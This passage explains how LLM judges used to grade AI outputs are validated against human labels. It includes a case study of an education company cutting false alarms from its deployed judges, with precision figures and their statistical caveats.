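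Missing verdicts can change which judge looks better. Where each judge gave a usable verdict, Opus matched the human label 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 matched it 90.8% of the time. But Opus gave usable verdicts on only 973 of the 1,000 responses, while GPT-5.5 gave them on 997. If missing verdicts count as failures, GPT-5.5 matched the human label on about 905 responses and Opus on about 890.

A much weaker check is to ask people whether they accept the judge's verdict. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read a judge's scores and explanations for 254 criteria, drawn from ten research reports, and marked 97.5% of them as reasonable. The annotators might still have given different scores themselves, since the MT-Bench labellers often called GPT-4's reasoning reasonable after making a different choice.

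Which output people check also matters. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several judge decisions into each final label, so the researchers had raters check the final labels. If a label depended on five independent decisions that were each right 95% of the time, all five would be right only 77% of the time. The six raters were the first author, three volunteers and two language models. The researchers report agreement with people and with models separately. Pooled agreement could look high just because the models agree with each other.

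Authors often label the validation data themselves. They know what the rubric means, but may share assumptions that an outsider wouldn't. Four of the five annotators in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) were authors, so the researchers compared the fifth annotator with the other four. The fifth agreed with the authors at least as much as the authors agreed with each other, which is reassuring, though one outsider is a small sample.

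### MagicSchool's false alarms

Most published checks use past cases or test questions. Li and colleagues recommend also running the judge on live cases before clinical use, without showing its verdicts to clinicians. The digest team could similarly run a new judge version alongside the old one for a few weeks before letting the new one choose any summaries.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, found that most warnings from the judges it had deployed were false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed 21 of these judges. Each judge looks for one fault, such as excessive praise or a reply that breaks off, and analysts review what it flags. Over six months, the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. An update to the underlying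 model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become less accurate.

The team chose a model for each judge and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear or widespread faults counted. For 16 of the 21 judges, it also required three to five runs to fail a response before showing it to an analyst as a priority. If runs were independent, a judge that wrongly failed a good response half the time would do so five times in a row only 3% of the time. But if a single run caught a real fault 90% of the time, all five runs would catch it only 59% of the time. Requiring repeated failures reduces false alarms but risks missing real faults, and it has no effect on a mistake that the judge makes every time.

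To see both effects, the team used two sets of artificial cases. One had 2,482 varied cases and showed how often the judges raised flags. The other had 570 human-reviewed severe failures that the judges were supposed to catch.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the varied cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real faults | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags confirmed) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
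| Severe failures caught by the worst judge | 73.3% | 100% |

This is a large practical improvement, because analysts now find a real fault in about one of every two flags instead of one in 167. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the repeated runs, since the team also changed models and rubrics. The readability judge went from flagging 11.3% of cases to flagging none, with only a single run per case. Two other single-run judges, for malformed and truncated replies, supplied 30 of the 43 confirmed flags. The judge for incomplete replies flagged 20 cases on all five runs, and every one of those flags was false. Only a person inspecting the cases could tell these repeated mistakes from real faults.

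The precision figures are less certain than they appear in the table. The team checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, so the rules may have dismissed some real faults. With 88 flags, the 95% interval for the later precision is about 39% to 59%. The team also used the same varied cases both to choose the new versions and to report the results, so precision on new cases may be lower. Five other judges, which checked whether replies followed instructions, still raised too many flags and are not included in these figures.

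The perfect score on severe failures partly reflects how the judges were selected, since the team accepted a judge for the most critical faults only if it caught every severe case. The cases were deliberately obvious, and some of the models that helped write them also served as judges. The smallest group had only 12 cases, so a judge that caught all of them could still have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The set doesn't measure how many moderate faults the stricter judges now miss.

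Measuring that on real traffic would take a lot of labelling. If one in a thousand unflagged responses had a fault, people would need to read about 3,000 of them at random to have a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Artificial cases are therefore a reasonable way to test for rare faults, but the team could add real cases as analysts and teachers find them. Rohlfs and colleagues also warn against using the all-runs-must-fail rule for live moderation, where a missed fault could reach a student.
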